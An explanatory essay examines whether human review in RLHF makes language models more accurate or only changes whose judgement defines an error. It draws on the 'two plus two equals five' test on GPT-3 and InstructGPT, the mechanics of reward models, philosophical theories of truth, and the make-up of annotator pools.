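# Human Review as a Standard of Truth in AI Systems, and Who Decides What Counts as an Error

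## What happens when people correct a model's answers?

In AI development, human review is the practice of having people judge what a model produces and using their judgements to train, test or correct the model. A *reviewer* is anyone whose judgement a developer uses this way. An *annotator* is a reviewer whom the developer hires for the job, usually with written instructions. Chatbot companies rely on annotators because simple automatic measures can't capture what makes an everyday answer good. In practice, an error is whatever the annotators mark as one. It is debatable whether this brings a model closer to the truth or only changes whose opinion it has to match.

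Munn, Magee and Arora (2023), in *Truth Machines*, ran a small test on GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI trained on internet text, and InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI made by training GPT-3 further on people's judgements. They gave the models, in every available size, the words "Two plus two equals" 100 times and restricted the reply to a single word. Larger models did worse, and some of them answered "five" as often as a quarter of the time.

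The "five" replies probably come from George Orwell's *1984*, in which the ruling Party can announce that two and two make five and everyone has to believe it. People often quote the line, so "five" follows "two plus two equals" on the internet far more often than any other wrong number. The replies to "one plus one equals" and "three plus three equals" varied much less, which fits the Orwell explanation better than bad arithmetic does.

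All but one of the models that had been through what Munn and colleagues call "human, consensual review" stopped producing "five". They list the exception as davinci 002. ChatGPT didn't produce "five" either in the few informal queries they tried, except when they asked what the Party announced in the novel, where "Five" is the correct answer.

The numbers are rough because they come from one prompt and 100 draws per model. If the measured rate is 25%, the true rate could easily be 17% or 33%, and a model that never produces "five" in 100 tries might still do so up to 3% of the time. The models are also years out of date. The sum is still useful because everybody knows the right answer, yet it is hard to say what the mistake was.

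### Was "five" an error?

By arithmetic, yes, and it doesn't matter what novelists, annotators or companies think about it.

A wrong answer may not count as an error if the standard is fidelity to the text that the model learned from. In *pre-training*, the long first stage of training, developers feed a model text and adjust it to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word). The penalty for a prediction is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that in the training text, "two plus two equals" is followed by "five" a quarter of the time and by "four" otherwise. A model that gives "five" a probability of 25% gets an average penalty of about 0.56, while a model that is 99% sure of "four" gets about 1.16. Pre-training therefore pushes the model towards answering "five" a quarter of the time, and by this standard it would be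 a mistake to answer "four" every time. A larger model can fit its text more closely, so it should get nearer to 25%.

The user's intent is harder to determine. A child doing homework who types "two plus two equals" wants "four", but someone typing out the Orwell line wants "five". *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, describes telling annotators to infer what the writer of each prompt intended, and acknowledges that an annotator could guess wrong. It also points out that predicting the next token on a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely, so GPT-3 could predict text very well and still be a poor assistant.

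### How verdicts get into the model

Ouyang and colleagues used *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that get high scores from a second model trained to predict human preferences. They first trained GPT-3 to imitate example answers that about 40 contractors had written. RLHF itself then runs in four steps.

An annotator compares four to nine answers to one prompt and ranks them. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 verdicts of the form "A is better than B". The recorded verdict on one item is called a *label*.

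The developers then combine the verdicts. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues had most comparisons labelled by only one contractor each, so there was usually no panel vote of the kind "consensual review" suggests. Instead, the team pooled everybody's labels into a single dataset. Annotators agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so the dataset contained many conflicting preferences, and the team had to fit one scoring function to all of them.

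That function is the *reward model*, the learned predictor of human preference. It gives every answer a number r, and the gap between two numbers stands for the chance that an annotator prefers one answer to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If annotators pick "four" over "five" nine times out of ten, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is log 9, or about 2.2 points in favour of "four". The predictions depend only on the gaps between scores, so the team had to choose a zero point, and they used the average score of the annotators' own example answers. A high score means only that these annotators would probably pick the answer. If they had preferred "five" nine times out of ten, the same equation would have put "five" ahead by 2.2 points.

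Finally, the developers train the language model against the reward model. The language model answers new prompts (about 31,000 in this case), the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the language model towards higher scores. No person labels anything at this stage. Annotators may well never have seen "Two plus two equals", in which case the reward model's low score for "five" is extrapolated from their judgments of other answers.

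There is a brake on all this. The training objective subtracts a penalty when the model's probabilities drift from where they stood before the reinforcement learning, and a coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. Leaving other terms aside, the best the model can do under that objective has a simple form:

new odds = old odds × e^(score gap / β)

If the odds start at 3 to 1 in favour of "four" and the gap is 2.2, setting β to 1 raises the odds to 27 to 1, and "five" falls from 25% to just under 4%. Setting β to 0.5 raises the odds to 243 to 1, and "five" falls to about 0.4%. The model's old text habits are still the starting point, but the developer's choice of β determines how much they affect the answer.

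OpenAI also mixed some of the original pre-training data back in, because RLHF alone made the model worse on several standard language tests. The final InstructGPT model was therefore trained both to give answers that annotators would prefer and to predict text from the internet.

GPT-3 already produced "four" most of the time, so none of this teaches a model to add. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the company's announcement of InstructGPT, reports that the extra training used less than 2% of the computation and data of pre-training, and suggests thinking of it as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had. On that view, the annotators' verdicts changed which of two available answers the model gives by default. ChatGPT's correct answer about the novel, "Five", fits this view, since the model had evidently retained the Orwell line.

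### Did RLHF remove "five"?

The test can't really show that. A footnote to the same announcement discloses that the InstructGPT models available to customers came from a "similar but slightly different" method from the one in the paper. Hardly anyone noticed this, and the LessWrong forum post *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* is partly its writer's apology for spending months attributing the odd behaviour of one of these models, text-davinci-002, to RLHF.

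According to *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023), OpenAI trained text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that people had written and model outputs that annotators had rated 7 out of 7. Only text-davinci-003 went through reinforcement learning with a reward model.

The exception in the arithmetic test is presumably text-davinci-002 (not to be confused with OpenAI's current *davinci-002*, a base model with no instruction training). The lack of RLHF doesn't seem to be enough to explain why "five" survived there, because text-davinci-001 had also skipped RLHF, and Munn and colleagues report no second exception. Text-davinci-001 was built from GPT-3, while text-davinci-002 was built from a model whose training data included billions of lines of computer code. That difference might be the reason, but one prompt and one exception aren't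 enough to separate the possible causes.

The broader claim does hold up. With either method, annotators' verdicts determine which answers the model learns to favour, and "five" mostly disappeared after that kind of training.

### Improvement and relocation

Developers use the term *ground truth* for the labels they treat as correct when they train or score a model, and they use it loosely. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a documentation page for developers, applies it (in quotation marks) to human-written responses that show a model how it should respond. Those responses may be excellent, but they still reflect somebody's judgment of what a good response looks like.

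An *external standard* is something that can show reviewers to be wrong even when they all agree, such as a measurement, a proof or a later event. Counting pebbles, for example, can check the sum of two plus two. Ground truth often matches the external standard, and the distinction doesn't matter when every annotator knows the answer. But when all the annotators are mistaken, the ground truth contains their mistake, and a model that reproduces it gets full marks.

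With those terms there are two claims to make about any round of human review.

*Improvement* means that the model makes fewer errors by a standard independent of the reviewers. Checking for it requires counting errors on a fixed set of questions, by a fixed external standard, before and after the corrections. The count does not depend on whether the reviewers prefer the new answers.

*Relocation* means that a different party's judgement now determines what counts as an error. This change does not by itself improve accuracy.

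Human review of the Orwell sum both changed the standard and improved the answers. Before the review, the standard was the habits of people who write on the internet, and "five" fairly reflected them. Afterwards, it was the preferences of OpenAI's annotators. Wrong sums also became rarer because the annotators could add. This is an improvement by the standard of arithmetic, which doesn't depend on OpenAI or its contractors.

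If Orwell's Party had hired the annotators, the pipeline and its equations would be the same, but the model would answer "five" to two plus two nearly every time. The standard would have moved just as far, and the model would be far less accurate. So evidence that the standard moved doesn't show whether the answers improved. To determine that, we need to know how reliable the new judges are on the question at hand, and simple addition is about the easiest case.

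Munn and colleagues put "error" in quotation marks when they describe the result, and they treat the demand for truth as something like a design brief. Someone who wants literary associations should pick a model without the extra training, and someone who wants the agreed answer should pick a heavily trained one. As an account of relocation this seems right. As an account of the sum it undersells what happened, because "four" isn't correct on account of being the agreed answer. They don't go all the way down that road themselves, and they argue that developers should also test claims against some kind of reality, however imperfectly anyone understands it. (Whether agreement could ever make an answer true is a separate and much older dispute.)

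### Where the standard can come from

By default, a model repeats what its training text says. Munn and colleagues imagine a machine trained only on European texts from before 1500, which would put the Earth at the centre of the universe and never conclude, as Copernicus did, that it orbits the Sun. Human review wouldn't necessarily correct the error, because annotators from the same period would have approved the answer.

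Annotators follow instructions that somebody else writes, and the writers' judgement can show up in the model's answers. Ouyang and colleagues asked InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed. It answered that this can't be predicted accurately because too many factors are involved, although, as they note, the pumpkin would very probably explode. The answer was arguably still better than GPT-3's, which was that the pumpkin is a strong magnet. They suspect that the hedging comes partly from their own instruction to reward answers that admit uncertainty. They also say that the procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their annotators and themselves.

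A developer can also leave the comparing to an *AI judge*, a model that scores or compares other models' outputs in place of a human reviewer. The judge's own standard comes from its training text, its annotators or the instructions in its prompt, so anyone tracing the standard to its source has to go back at least one more step.

Alternatively, the developer can use an external check and reward the model only when its answer matches a calculator's. This is plainly the best option for sums, because it works even if every annotator is wrong about the answer. But "Two plus two equals" could also be the start of a quotation from *1984*, in which case the external check is the book, where anyone can find "five". Each check is reliable for its own question, but a person has to judge which question the user was asking with four words and no context.

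## Can agreement make an answer true?

An external standard can show that a unanimous panel is wrong only if the question has an answer that doesn't depend on the panel's agreement. The number of pebbles in a pile plainly doesn't depend on it. It is less clear whether the same is true of a label such as "rude", and some philosophers have tied truth in general to what people agree on, or would agree on. If truth were simply whatever the current judges agree on, human review could improve a model only by the judges' own standard.

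Reviewers can be *tracking* an error, judging correctly or incorrectly a fact that doesn't depend on their verdict, as a doctor does when checking an X-ray for a fracture. They can also be *constituting* the error, which means their verdict makes the answer right or wrong. Parents naming a baby are in that position, because there is no name for them to get wrong until they choose one.

### What makes a statement true?

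The common-sense answer is the correspondence theory, that a belief is true if and only if it corresponds to a fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truth* (2006) gives the example of the belief that Samuel Ramey sings. The world contains a fact made up of Ramey and the property of singing, and the parts of the belief match the parts of that fact. But nobody has fully explained what "corresponds" means. Matching parts works for the belief about Ramey, but "no reviewer noticed the mistake" seems to need a negative fact, and it isn't clear that the world contains negative facts.

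According to the coherence theory, a belief is true if and only if it belongs to a coherent system of beliefs. This avoids the puzzle about correspondence, but it no longer ties truth to the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it is hard to hold the theory without some form of idealism, the view that reality is in some way made of thought. Another worry is that more than one system can be coherent. Orwell's Party rewrites old newspapers to match its latest claims, so its official beliefs might be very coherent.

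The American pragmatists looked at what true beliefs do for people. William James held that a true idea is one that works, in the long run and on the whole. *The Pragmatic Theory of Truth* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2019) raises the obvious objection that some falsehoods are useful and some truths are useless. John Dewey tied truth to testing instead, and held that a claim is neither true nor false until somebody has investigated it. This is hard to believe, because it implies that if a chatbot gives the wrong date, the answer isn't false until somebody checks it.

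According to the consensus theory, a statement is true if everyone would agree to it after a free and fair discussion. The main problem with this theory is that people can reason flawlessly, agree, and still be mistaken.

### Peirce and the end of inquiry

The most famous definition of truth by agreement comes from Charles Sanders Peirce (1878), who defined truth in *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* as "the opinion which is fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate". By "fated" he meant only that the agreement was sure to happen. His definition gives very little support to deciding what is true by counting votes, because it requires the eventual agreement of everyone who investigates.

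One of Peirce's examples is the speed of light. One researcher works from the transits of Venus, another from the eclipses of Jupiter's moons, and others use laboratory methods. Their figures may differ at first, but they converge as each researcher improves the method, without anyone having to give way for the sake of agreement. Peirce wrote in a manuscript that the conclusion investigators finally reach "depends entirely upon the observations".

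A vote taken today only counts the opinions people hold now. Peirce allowed that perversity might lead everyone to accept an arbitrary proposition for as long as the human race lasts, but he held that this wouldn't make it the opinion that investigation leads to. If another species came along afterwards and investigated properly, he thought it would reach the true opinion.

Some facts seem to be out of reach of any investigation, such as what a shepherd muttered in an empty field in 1300. Peirce replied that you can't know this in advance, since a few years earlier nobody would have expected to learn what the stars are made of. His reply is reasonable for the stars but less convincing for the shepherd's words. He later tied truth to what people would agree on, rather than what they will agree on. By 1901 he was describing truth as agreement with an "ideal limit" that endless investigation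 would approach, so a statement can be true even if nobody ever reaches that limit. *Peirce on Truth as the Predestinate Opinion* (Atkins, 2018) also describes a later formulation, in which truth is what people would believe if they could find the right method of inquiry.

A deeper problem is explaining why the investigators would converge at all. The natural explanation for their agreeing on a speed for light is that light travels at that speed. But then the agreement results from the truth, and the correspondence theorist can say that the agreement didn't make the figure true. Peirce thought correspondence was useless as an account of what truth does for inquirers, though he didn't think it was false.

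Peirce's definition of truth gives no authority to a set of labels. OpenAI's contractors ranked some answers, and the inquiry stopped there. When annotators agree, it may be because they all had the same instructions. Peirce called this way of settling opinion the method of authority, and he thought that when it prevailed in the Middle Ages, "truth" meant little more than the Catholic faith.

### Why Habermas gave up the consensus theory

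The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas developed the modern consensus theory in the early 1970s, most fully in the essay "Wahrheitstheorien" ("Theories of Truth", 1973). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* quotes an early formulation in which a statement's truth condition is "the potential assent of all others". For Habermas, this assent counts only if everybody with something relevant to contribute can take part with an equal voice, they are free to say what they honestly think, and nobody puts pressure on anybody.

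He soon saw problems with this and never allowed the essay to appear in English. Any claim, however well justified, might still be false. Habermas (1998), in *Communicative Ethics*, calls this the "cautionary" use of the word "true". Justification can also change over time, while the truth about a settled matter does not. In 1950 a biologist had good grounds for saying that human cells have 48 chromosomes. By 1960 those grounds were gone, though the cells themselves had not changed.

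By the time he published *Truth and Justification* in German in 1999, Habermas held that the objective world makes a factual statement true. On this view, agreement among people who have argued the matter through is a sign of truth, and usually the best one available, since people can only get at the facts through language and reasons. But truth "transcends justification", as he put it (quoted in Ueda, 2020, *Kantian Pragmatism and the Habermasian Anti-Deflationist Account of Truth*). The more social view still has defenders. Giladi's *Truth isn't correspondence with the facts*, for example, describes the search for truth as a never-ending attempt to reach agreement through open and honest communication.

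Habermas kept an agreement-based account for moral rightness because, he argues, moral norms regulate relations between people, which consist partly of what those people believe and recognise. Planets, by contrast, don't depend on what anyone believes about them. He therefore writes that rational acceptability "merely points to" the truth of a factual statement, but that it helps to make a moral norm valid.

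Habermas sets a demanding standard for agreement. For him, a norm is valid when everyone concerned could jointly accept, without coercion, what would happen to each person's interests and values if people generally followed it. He also insists on real discussion, so it isn't enough for one thoughtful person to imagine what the others would say. An annotator who clicks "harmful" alone, on behalf of millions of users who never hear about it, isn't doing anything like this. Even if Habermas is right that agreement can help make something morally right (other philosophers think that moral claims report facts, or that they report nothing), it doesn't follow that annotators' agreement does.

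### Is there anything to aim at beyond justification?

Richard Rorty, an American philosopher, thought Habermas had revised his position in the wrong direction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas (1929—2026)* lists Rorty among critics who regard universally valid truth as an ethnocentric projection, in which one culture mistakes its own standards for everyone's.

Rorty argues in *Is Truth a Goal of Enquiry?* (1995) that if you doubt a belief, you can look for more reasons for and against it and find out whether they satisfy people who know the subject, but you can't then compare the belief with the truth itself. He thought a goal has to be something you can tell whether you are approaching. You can tell when you have justified a belief to your peers, but you have no separate way to tell that it is also true, so the instruction "aim at truth" adds nothing to "justify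 what you say".

The usual reply is that whole communities have been wrong, as biologists were about the human chromosome count. The American zoologist Theophilus Painter settled on 48 in 1923, and textbooks repeated the figure for about thirty years. In 1956 Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan published a count of 46, made from better preparations. Tjio and Levan mention colleagues who had been studying human liver cells the year before and gave up because they kept counting 46 chromosomes instead of 48. If a panel of biologists had been labelling answers in 1950, it would have marked a model's correct answer of 46 as an error.

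Rorty would say that when we call the biologists of 1950 justified but wrong about the number of human chromosomes, we mean that a later and better-informed audience no longer accepts their reasons. He didn't deny that people had 46 chromosomes all along, but he denied that aiming for "the truth", in addition to justified belief, helps anyone find this out.

As advice about method, this is hard to fault. Tjio and Levan could reach the truth only through better slides. But the colleagues who stopped work had both their peers' opinion and the cells to go on, and the cells were the better guide. Rorty could reply that counting is one of the reasons good biologists respect. In that case the reasons justify the answer, and the peers matter only so far as they respond to those reasons. A developer who takes "justify it to your peers" to mean "get reviewers to approve it" will leave out the check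 against the evidence, which is what caught the biologists' mistake.

### Which comes first, the verdict or the error?

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them. A complete list of what the gods love wouldn't settle the question, because they might love exactly the pious acts in either case. In the same way, a panel with a perfect record on dates doesn't thereby decide when things happened. You would expect a perfect record both from judges who never miss a fact and from judges whose verdicts make answers true.

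Crispin Wright, a British philosopher, developed the question into a test of the order of determination in *Truth and Objectivity* (1992). The test starts from a statement of this form:

If conditions C hold, then a judge would call x an error if and only if x is an error.

Roughly stated, Wright requires four things for the judge's verdict to determine what counts as an error. People must be able to know the statement is true just by understanding the concepts, without checking the judge's record. The description of conditions C must be substantial, so "whatever it takes to get it right" doesn't count. Whether C holds must not depend on which things are errors. And there must be no better explanation of the match between verdicts and errors, such as that the judge is good at detecting errors. Wright's standard contrast is between colour and shape. The verdicts of normal observers in good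 light have a fair claim to determine what is red, but measuring an object can show that they were wrong about its shape.

Suppose a model dates *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* to 1887. Reviewers mark this as an error because the essay came out in 1878. If they had all relied on a website with the digits swapped, they would have approved the answer, and it would still have been wrong. Even an excellent judge, such as a careful historian with access to the original magazine, could get the date wrong, for instance if the magazine misprinted it, and understanding the concept of a date doesn't rule that out. The reviewers' judgments therefore track the date rather than determine it.

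Whether a comment is rude depends partly on people's reactions. It is odd to suppose that a remark is rude in some community if nobody there, knowing the full situation, would ever find it so. The conditions under which a reaction counts are hard to state, because "a socially competent person" may just mean somebody who can tell what is rude, and that would break Wright's third requirement. But even if verdicts determine rudeness, they are the verdicts of the community where the remark is made, and annotators usually don't belong to it. An annotator in Manila who judges a joke between two Glaswegian friends is trying to report how Glaswegians would take it, and can get it wrong.

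Suppose a company tells its model to write "sign in" and never "log in". "Log in" is an error only because the company says so, and the company can change its mind. But while the rule exists, whether an answer breaks it is a matter of fact that a text search can check, and ten annotators who all overlook a "log in" are all wrong. With a rule like "sound friendly", the company might decide that whatever the annotators call friendly counts as friendly for its purposes. An answer then breaks the rule if the annotators judge it unfriendly, because the company gave them the power to decide what counts. Making their verdict final isn't enough to give them that power, since a referee's decision can be final and still be mistaken.

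The same reviewers can therefore have a different relation to the truth on different labels, sometimes within one answer. This fits pluralism, a family of theories on which truth may consist in different things in different areas. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pluralist Theories of Truth* traces pluralism's roots to William James.

### Agreement in language and agreement in opinion

Agreement might also matter, even for dates and sums, because people have to agree on what words mean before they can say anything true or false.

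In section 241 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), an imagined critic asks Ludwig Wittgenstein whether he is saying that human agreement decides what is true. Wittgenstein replies that what people *say* is true or false, and that they agree in the language they use, which isn't an agreement in opinions. In section 242 he adds that communication also requires a good deal of agreement in judgements, and he compares this to measuring. Describing a method of measurement is different from stating a result, but if people with rulers never got consistent results, nobody would call it "measuring".

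The speed of light, which Peirce used as an example, now has a numerical value set by agreement. In 1983 an international conference defined the metre so that light travels at exactly 299,792,458 metres per second. The agreement made that number correct by fixing the length of the metre, but it did not change how fast light travels.

Annotation projects also need agreement in language. If two annotators disagree about half of the comments they label "toxic", one of them may be bad at spotting toxic comments, or they may mean different things by the word, in which case labeling more carefully won't make them agree.

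In section 258 Wittgenstein imagines someone who writes "S" in a diary whenever a certain private sensation occurs. The diarist cannot check whether today's sensation is the same as last week's. Wittgenstein writes that "whatever is going to seem right to me is right", which only means that we can't talk about "right" here.

Saul Kripke built an argument about addition on these passages in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose that you have never added numbers as large as 57, and you now work out 68 + 57 and get 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant "quus", where

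x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

In that case you should have answered 5. Every sum you have ever done fits both functions, so your past answers can't settle which one you meant. Your dispositions can't either. You are disposed to make some mistakes, and a disposition only shows what you will say, not what you ought to say. (Developers meet a practical cousin of this problem when they fit a reward model, since many different scoring functions agree on any finite set of comparisons and differ on the next prompt.)

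Kripke answers the problem on Wittgenstein's behalf by giving up the search for a fact inside your head and looking at when people say that someone means addition. They accept you as an adder if your answers match theirs often enough, and they call it a mistake when you give an answer they wouldn't, but the diarist has nobody to do this.

### Could everybody be wrong?

If an error is a departure from what the community does, the community itself seems unable to make one. Simon Blackburn, in *The Individual Strikes Back* (1984), questioned whether moving from one person to many helps. If a person can't be right when whatever seems right to them counts as right, a group might not be able to either.

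Kripke warns against reading him as saying that the correct sum is, by definition, the one nearly everybody would give. That definition would only replace one person's dispositions with everybody's, and people also share dispositions to make mistakes. His claim is about when people are entitled to call something an error.

This still allows a community to be wrong by its own practice, as most mistaken communities have been. Biologists in 1950 agreed that humans had 48 chromosomes, but their practice of counting included recounting when somebody doubted the result, and by that practice the figure was wrong. The same is true of Orwell's Party. The forbidden book in *1984* says that two and two might make five in philosophy or politics, but had to make four when someone was designing a gun or an aeroplane. The Party therefore still uses ordinary arithmetic to build its guns, and by that arithmetic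 "five" is a mistake.

The reading is hard to accept for a community whose members all say that 68 + 57 is 5, still say so after every check they know, and build everything accordingly. No member would have grounds for calling the answer an error. Outsiders could, but they would be applying their own practice. Later in the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein asks what it would be like for everybody to believe that twice two is five, and he suggests that such people might have a different calculus, or a technique that we wouldn't call calculating. That seems right for sums, because it's doubtful that these people are adding at all. It is less satisfying for claims about the world, since people who all said that a contaminated river was safe to drink would still fall ill.

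### "Truth is a lie"

Aroyo and Welty (2015), who collect labels professionally, argue in *Truth Is a Lie* that truth is "entirely relative" everywhere except in mathematics, and that consensus is the nearest thing to it. In their task, annotators read a sentence from a medical text and say what relation it expresses between two highlighted terms.

One sentence reports that patients with severe kidney failure who were given gadolinium agents show signs of the disease nephrogenic systemic fibrosis. Some annotators said that it expresses the relation "cause", and others said "side effect". By the official definitions, "cause" means that the drug is strictly sufficient for the disease, while "side effect" means only that the disease may arise from the drug. Most experts couldn't tell which relation the sentence expressed. Aroyo and Welty reasonably conclude that it has no single correct label.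 They also found that the amount of disagreement is informative. Everybody agreed about a sentence saying that antibiotics are the first treatment for typhus, but answers were split on one saying that, when antibiotics were in short supply, DDT was used against the insects that carry typhus.

But all of this concerns what a sentence expresses. Whether gadolinium can cause the disease is a different question, which doctors answer by following patients. Aroyo and Welty's results depend on this distinction. Their medical experts tended to mark relations that a sentence didn't express because they knew from their training that the relations were true. One sentence merely mentioned a relationship between haemophilia and a joint disease that comes with it, but the experts labelled it "causes". The crowd read more literally and marked no relation. Describing the experts' label as a mistake requires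 a fact about the sentence and a fact about haemophilia, both independent of the experts' opinion.

*Truth Is a Lie* also has a table of accuracy scores, in which the crowd gets 81% overall and the experts 79%. If the crowd's verdict determined the truth, the crowd as a whole would score 100% by definition. Aroyo and Welty also reject the belief in one correct answer while complaining that it is pervasive in their field. If consensus were the nearest thing to truth, the belief's popularity would count in its favor.

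What a sentence means does depend on how people use and understand the language, so for labels about meaning it makes sense to record the whole spread of readings instead of forcing a single answer. But the hired annotators don't seem to determine the meaning themselves. Aroyo and Welty found that the spread settled somewhere between 15 and 20 workers per sentence. It looked different with 10 workers, and kept the same pattern with up to 50. That is how a sample behaves when it is large enough to estimate something about a wider population. The annotators' answers estimate how readers in general would understand the sentence, and they can be wrong if the annotators aren't typical readers.

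## Whose judgements does a label carry?

The annotators who read medical sentences for Aroyo and Welty served as a sample of readers. A company may instead want annotators to apply its rules exactly as its own staff would, or it may think the public should decide a question and want a panel of ordinary people to answer it. All of these projects produce the same kind of dataset, in which some answers are labelled "harmful". But the labels represent different people's opinions, so a label that is a mistake in one project can be correct in another.

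### Three roles for an annotator

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles, which he calls extension, evidence and authority.

In *extension*, annotators stand in for the designers, who don't have time to judge every answer. Suppose the designers think a chatbot shouldn't comment on a user's weight unless the user brings it up. The annotator has to work out what the designers would say about an answer the designers have never seen. It makes sense to hire people who already think like the designers, and to drop those who keep disagreeing with them. The designers can instruct annotators to choose the answer that best fits company policy. To check the work, the designers can label some items themselves (developers call these gold labels) and see how often the annotators match them. Disagreement is noise, so a yes-or-no label is usually enough. The designers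 can also overrule any label they dislike, because the annotators were trying to report the designers' opinion.

When labels serve as *evidence*, the annotators know something the designers don't, such as whether a chatbot has given the right dose of a medicine. The designers should then look for people with the relevant expertise and ask what they know. Coyne accepts *inter-annotator agreement* (how often annotators give the same label) as a check here, since people who respond to the same fact should tend to agree.

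Annotators' judgements can also be evidence of what a community thinks, for example whether people in Lagos would find a joke offensive. The designers could hire one person who knows opinion in Lagos very well, but designers usually ask a representative sample. Disagreement among the annotators is then part of the answer, as it was with the medical sentences, so Coyne recommends giving the reward model the percentage who take offence. Gold labels are no use here, because the designers don't know what people in Lagos think.

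In *authority*, the annotators settle the question. Their verdict gives the designers a reason to act because of who the annotators are, without having to be shown correct by a further standard. In the terms of the philosophical debate, their verdict constitutes the answer, whereas annotators in the other two roles track something other than their own verdict. Coyne doubts that a lone annotator could have this power. A group might, if it is a random or representative selection of the population and the designers have agreed to be bound by it. He compares such a group to a "mini-legislature". The instructions should make clear what a vote will do, for example by asking whether the system should be able to produce an answer at all. Scoring members against gold labels would make as little sense as expelling legislators who vote against the government. Majority rule is the natural way to combine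 their votes, but it needs a moral defence if the same minority keeps losing.

Coyne argues that annotators can have authority over the people who hire them, pay them and write their questions, and compares them to independent agencies, which governments set up and then leave alone. The comparison works only if annotators have similar protection. The head of an independent agency usually keeps the job after an unwelcome ruling, but most annotators have no such guarantee.

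The extension role is incompatible with the authority role, because choosing annotators for their agreement with the designers removes the independence that gave the panel its standing. Extension usually conflicts with evidence too, because the designers' opinion about harm can differ from the actual harm, and an annotator must then choose which to report. The two don't conflict when the designers want only to follow the community's standards, since an annotator who reports those standards accurately also does what the designers would have done.

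A judgement can have authority partly because it is good evidence of the facts. Coyne borrows an example from the philosopher David Estlund, who argues that a jury's verdict binds people partly because juries tend to get the facts right and partly because the court picks jurors at random.

### The people behind InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues found their 40 or so contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI, and screened candidates with four tests. In the first two, candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model answers, and the researchers compared the results with their own. In the third, candidates wrote replies to delicate prompts, which the researchers rated from 1 to 7. In the fourth, candidates said which topics and cultural groups they felt comfortable judging sensitive speech about. The researchers used soft cut-offs of 75% agreement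 on the first two tests and a score of 6 on the third, and made the final choice subjectively.

Three of the four tests measured how well a candidate matched the researchers' judgement. The researchers also wrote the instructions and answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room, which is why they say that "we are aligning to our preferences". The labels are mostly an extension of the researchers' judgement.

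Nineteen contractors answered an anonymous demographic survey. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, or about four, four and three people. About three-quarters were under 35, nobody was 65 or over, and 89% had a degree. The contractors got the job by agreeing with OpenAI's researchers and worked from their instructions, so the labels largely reflect the researchers' judgement rather than the South and Southeast Asian views that the nationalities might suggest. Even the safeguard against American defaults, a warning that "the president" doesn't necessarily mean the American one, came from OpenAI's instructions.

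A change of priorities partway through the project shows how much the instructions mattered. When the contractors labelled the training data, the researchers told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, the researchers told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, since this was "what we really care about". They had not used this order in training because teaching a model when to refuse involves difficult design decisions. The later rule still let a much more helpful answer win if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and the stakes were low.

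Suppose a user asks for an article arguing that a vaccine causes an illness it doesn't cause. One response is a persuasive article, and the other politely explains that the claim is false. A conscientious contractor would probably have preferred the article during training and the correction during the evaluation. The label would change even though the contractor's own opinion and the facts about the vaccine stayed the same.

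Ouyang and colleagues tested whether their results depended on which contractors they hired. They recruited a second group from the same two companies, without the screening tests, and kept its labels out of the training data. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first group did, and its members agreed with each other 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the screened group. In another test, the researchers split the contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the preferences of the contractors they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of the remaining group 69.6% of the time. The choice of people from this labour pool therefore made little difference, but the experiments did not test whether bringing in people from outside it would matter.

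In 2023, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues introduced OpinionsQA, an early test comparing language models with the wider public. They put 1,498 questions from US opinion polls to several models and compared the answers with those of 60 groups of Americans. Models trained only on text tended to be closest to people with lower incomes and moderate politics, while OpenAI's models trained on human feedback were closer to liberals, graduates and people with higher incomes. Most of InstructGPT's surveyed annotators were also graduates. This overlap only suggests that annotators caused the shift, because the instructions, the prompts and the training method could each have caused it. PRISM, a dataset from 2024, was designed to make such questions easier to study by linking the ratings of 1,500 people from 75 countries to a profile of each person.

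### Leaving the definitions to the crowd

Anthropic took a different approach in the same year as InstructGPT, mostly letting its crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant (Bai, Jones et al., 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Crowdworkers chatted with a model, saw two possible replies at each turn, and chose the better one. In a separate task, they tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful reply. The researchers picked people for the sophistication and variety of their conversations, on the theory that good writers would also be good judges, and didn't screen them for agreement with anyone.

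Bai and colleagues hoped that the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for lighter checking, which is why Coyne classes the project as evidence. But when they reviewed their workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, they found that about 20 people had produced about 80% of the data. These workers were all based in the United States, because spot checks had suggested that the wider pool did worse work. The researchers say they didn't study this systematically, so the limit on who could define "harmless" rested partly on their impressions of quality.

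The researchers later found that they agreed with their crowdworkers about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if both had picked replies at random. The meaning of this figure depends on the crowdworkers' role. If they were supposed to apply the researchers' judgement, they did it badly. If they were giving evidence about which replies were helpful, the researchers may have made some of the mistakes. A panel with real authority would have no duty to agree with the researchers.

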